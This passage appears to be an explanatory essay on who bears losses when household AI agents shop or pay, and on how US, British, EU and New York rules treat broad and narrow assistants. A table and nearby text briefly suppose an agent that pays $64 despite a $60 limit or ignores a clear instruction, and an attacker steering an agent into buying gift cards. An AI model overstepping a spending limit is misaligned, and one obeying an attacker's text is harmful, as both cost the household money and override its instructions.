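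Under an exception in the state law, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's software can cancel if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it, provided the person reports the mistake promptly and doesn't benefit from the goods. But the exception covers a mistake by the person, and it is unclear whether a mistake by the person's agent counts. Most online shops also show the order before payment, which gives the agent a chance to correct mistakes, even if it doesn't use that chance.

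Payment law protects people mainly against thieves. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For a debit card the limit can also be $50, but it rises if the customer is slow to report the problem. A payment generally counts as unauthorised only if somebody else made it without authority and the customer got no benefit. A customer who gives another person their debit card or password is usually responsible for that person's payments until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

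| What happened | Can the parent cancel the sale? | Would the payment count as unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|
| The parent approved the order, then regretted it | Only if the shop allows it | No |
| The agent ordered two cakes | Perhaps, if the shop gave no chance to correct it | Probably not |
| The agent paid $64 despite a $60 limit | Probably not | Unclear |
| An attacker made the agent buy gift cards for a stranger | Perhaps, but the goods may already be gone | Probably |

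These outcomes are likely, but the law isn't settled. Smith's reasoning could count against customers if courts applied it to payments. If an agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment. The Amazon case concerned hacking laws, so it doesn't decide that question, but customers can't count on "my agent did it" as a defence.

That leaves a claim against the assistant's maker, which might succeed if the product ignored a clear instruction. The claim would depend heavily on the terms the user accepted, and few people would sue over something as small as a second cake. For such mistakes, a shop's returns policy and the maker's goodwill probably matter more than any statute.

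The rules do give companies a strong reason to keep asking for approval. A tap on "Buy" helps the user catch a mistake, but is also good evidence that the user authorised the payment. Since many people approve requests without reading them, a confirmation can move the loss to the customer without preventing it. A single-use card protects the household better because it would refuse the $64 charge.

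### British and European rules

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has applied existing consumer law to AI agents instead of asking for narrow ones. In its guidance, it tells businesses that they are responsible for what their agents do, much as they are for what their employees do, even if another company supplied the agent. This gives a shop some reason to prefer a support agent with few functions, because it can test that agent more fully. The guidance doesn't limit how many accounts a household's own assistant may use.

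The authority can also designate very powerful technology companies for special rules. When it designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included AI-written search answers but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. Such rules are mainly about competition and could easily favour broader assistants, for example by requiring a phone maker to open its phones' functions to rivals.

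The European Union's AI Act comes closer to rewarding narrow design. Many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Systems intended for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone should get credit, count as high-risk and require measures such as risk management and human oversight. Setting timers and managing a family calendar are not listed, so the provider of an assistant limited to those jobs has few duties under the Act beyond making clear that people are dealing with AI.

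A general assistant is harder to classify under the Act. A family might ask it to sort applications from nannies, which closely resembles one of the listed high-risk uses. The provider can try to avoid the high-risk category by stating that the product is not for recruitment, and people using AI for purely personal purposes are largely outside the Act's duties on users. The Act may therefore encourage providers to describe their assistants narrowly more than to limit what the assistants can do, since one capable of screening applicants might still escape the stricter rules if its provider had plainly excluded that use.

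The Act has separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, which can be used in many different products. These companies must, for example, document how their models work, and suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. By default, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into that group. The duties depend on the model, not the household product, so a supplier would have the same duties whether a company used its model to switch on lights or to run a person's whole inbox.

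None of this limits how much of a mailbox an assistant may read for one errand. European privacy law does require companies to collect no more personal data than a purpose needs, which is similar in spirit to least privilege. But "help me run my life" is such a broad purpose that a company could use it to justify reading almost anything. The requirement is much easier to apply to a narrow skill, since a calendar function has no obvious need for bank letters.

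Regulation can also keep households on an older assistant by delaying the new one, as Apple says happened with Siri AI in the EU. Apple's customers there have a less capable Siri rather than a general one with better limits.

### New York's ban on chatbot toys

New York took a blunter approach, imposing a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys after safety tests alarmed lawmakers, according to a November 2026 headline shown beside Faisal (2026), *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*.

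A talking bear is narrow in that it can't send email, spend money or unlock a door, but its language model lets it talk about almost anything. Its user may be too young to recognise a bad answer like Alexa's penny challenge. Limiting the bear's permissions would do little about that, so a ban on the product makes more sense than it would for a calendar assistant.

The ban covers only toys, however, so a child who can't have a chatbot bear may still be able to talk to a similar model through the kitchen speaker or a parent's phone. Five years is also a long time for products that change this quickly, as Muse and Dots did not exist four months ago. Still, this is the only rule discussed here that clearly pushes makers back towards a narrow design. A company selling a talking bear in New York can presumably still give it a fixed set of recorded phrases.
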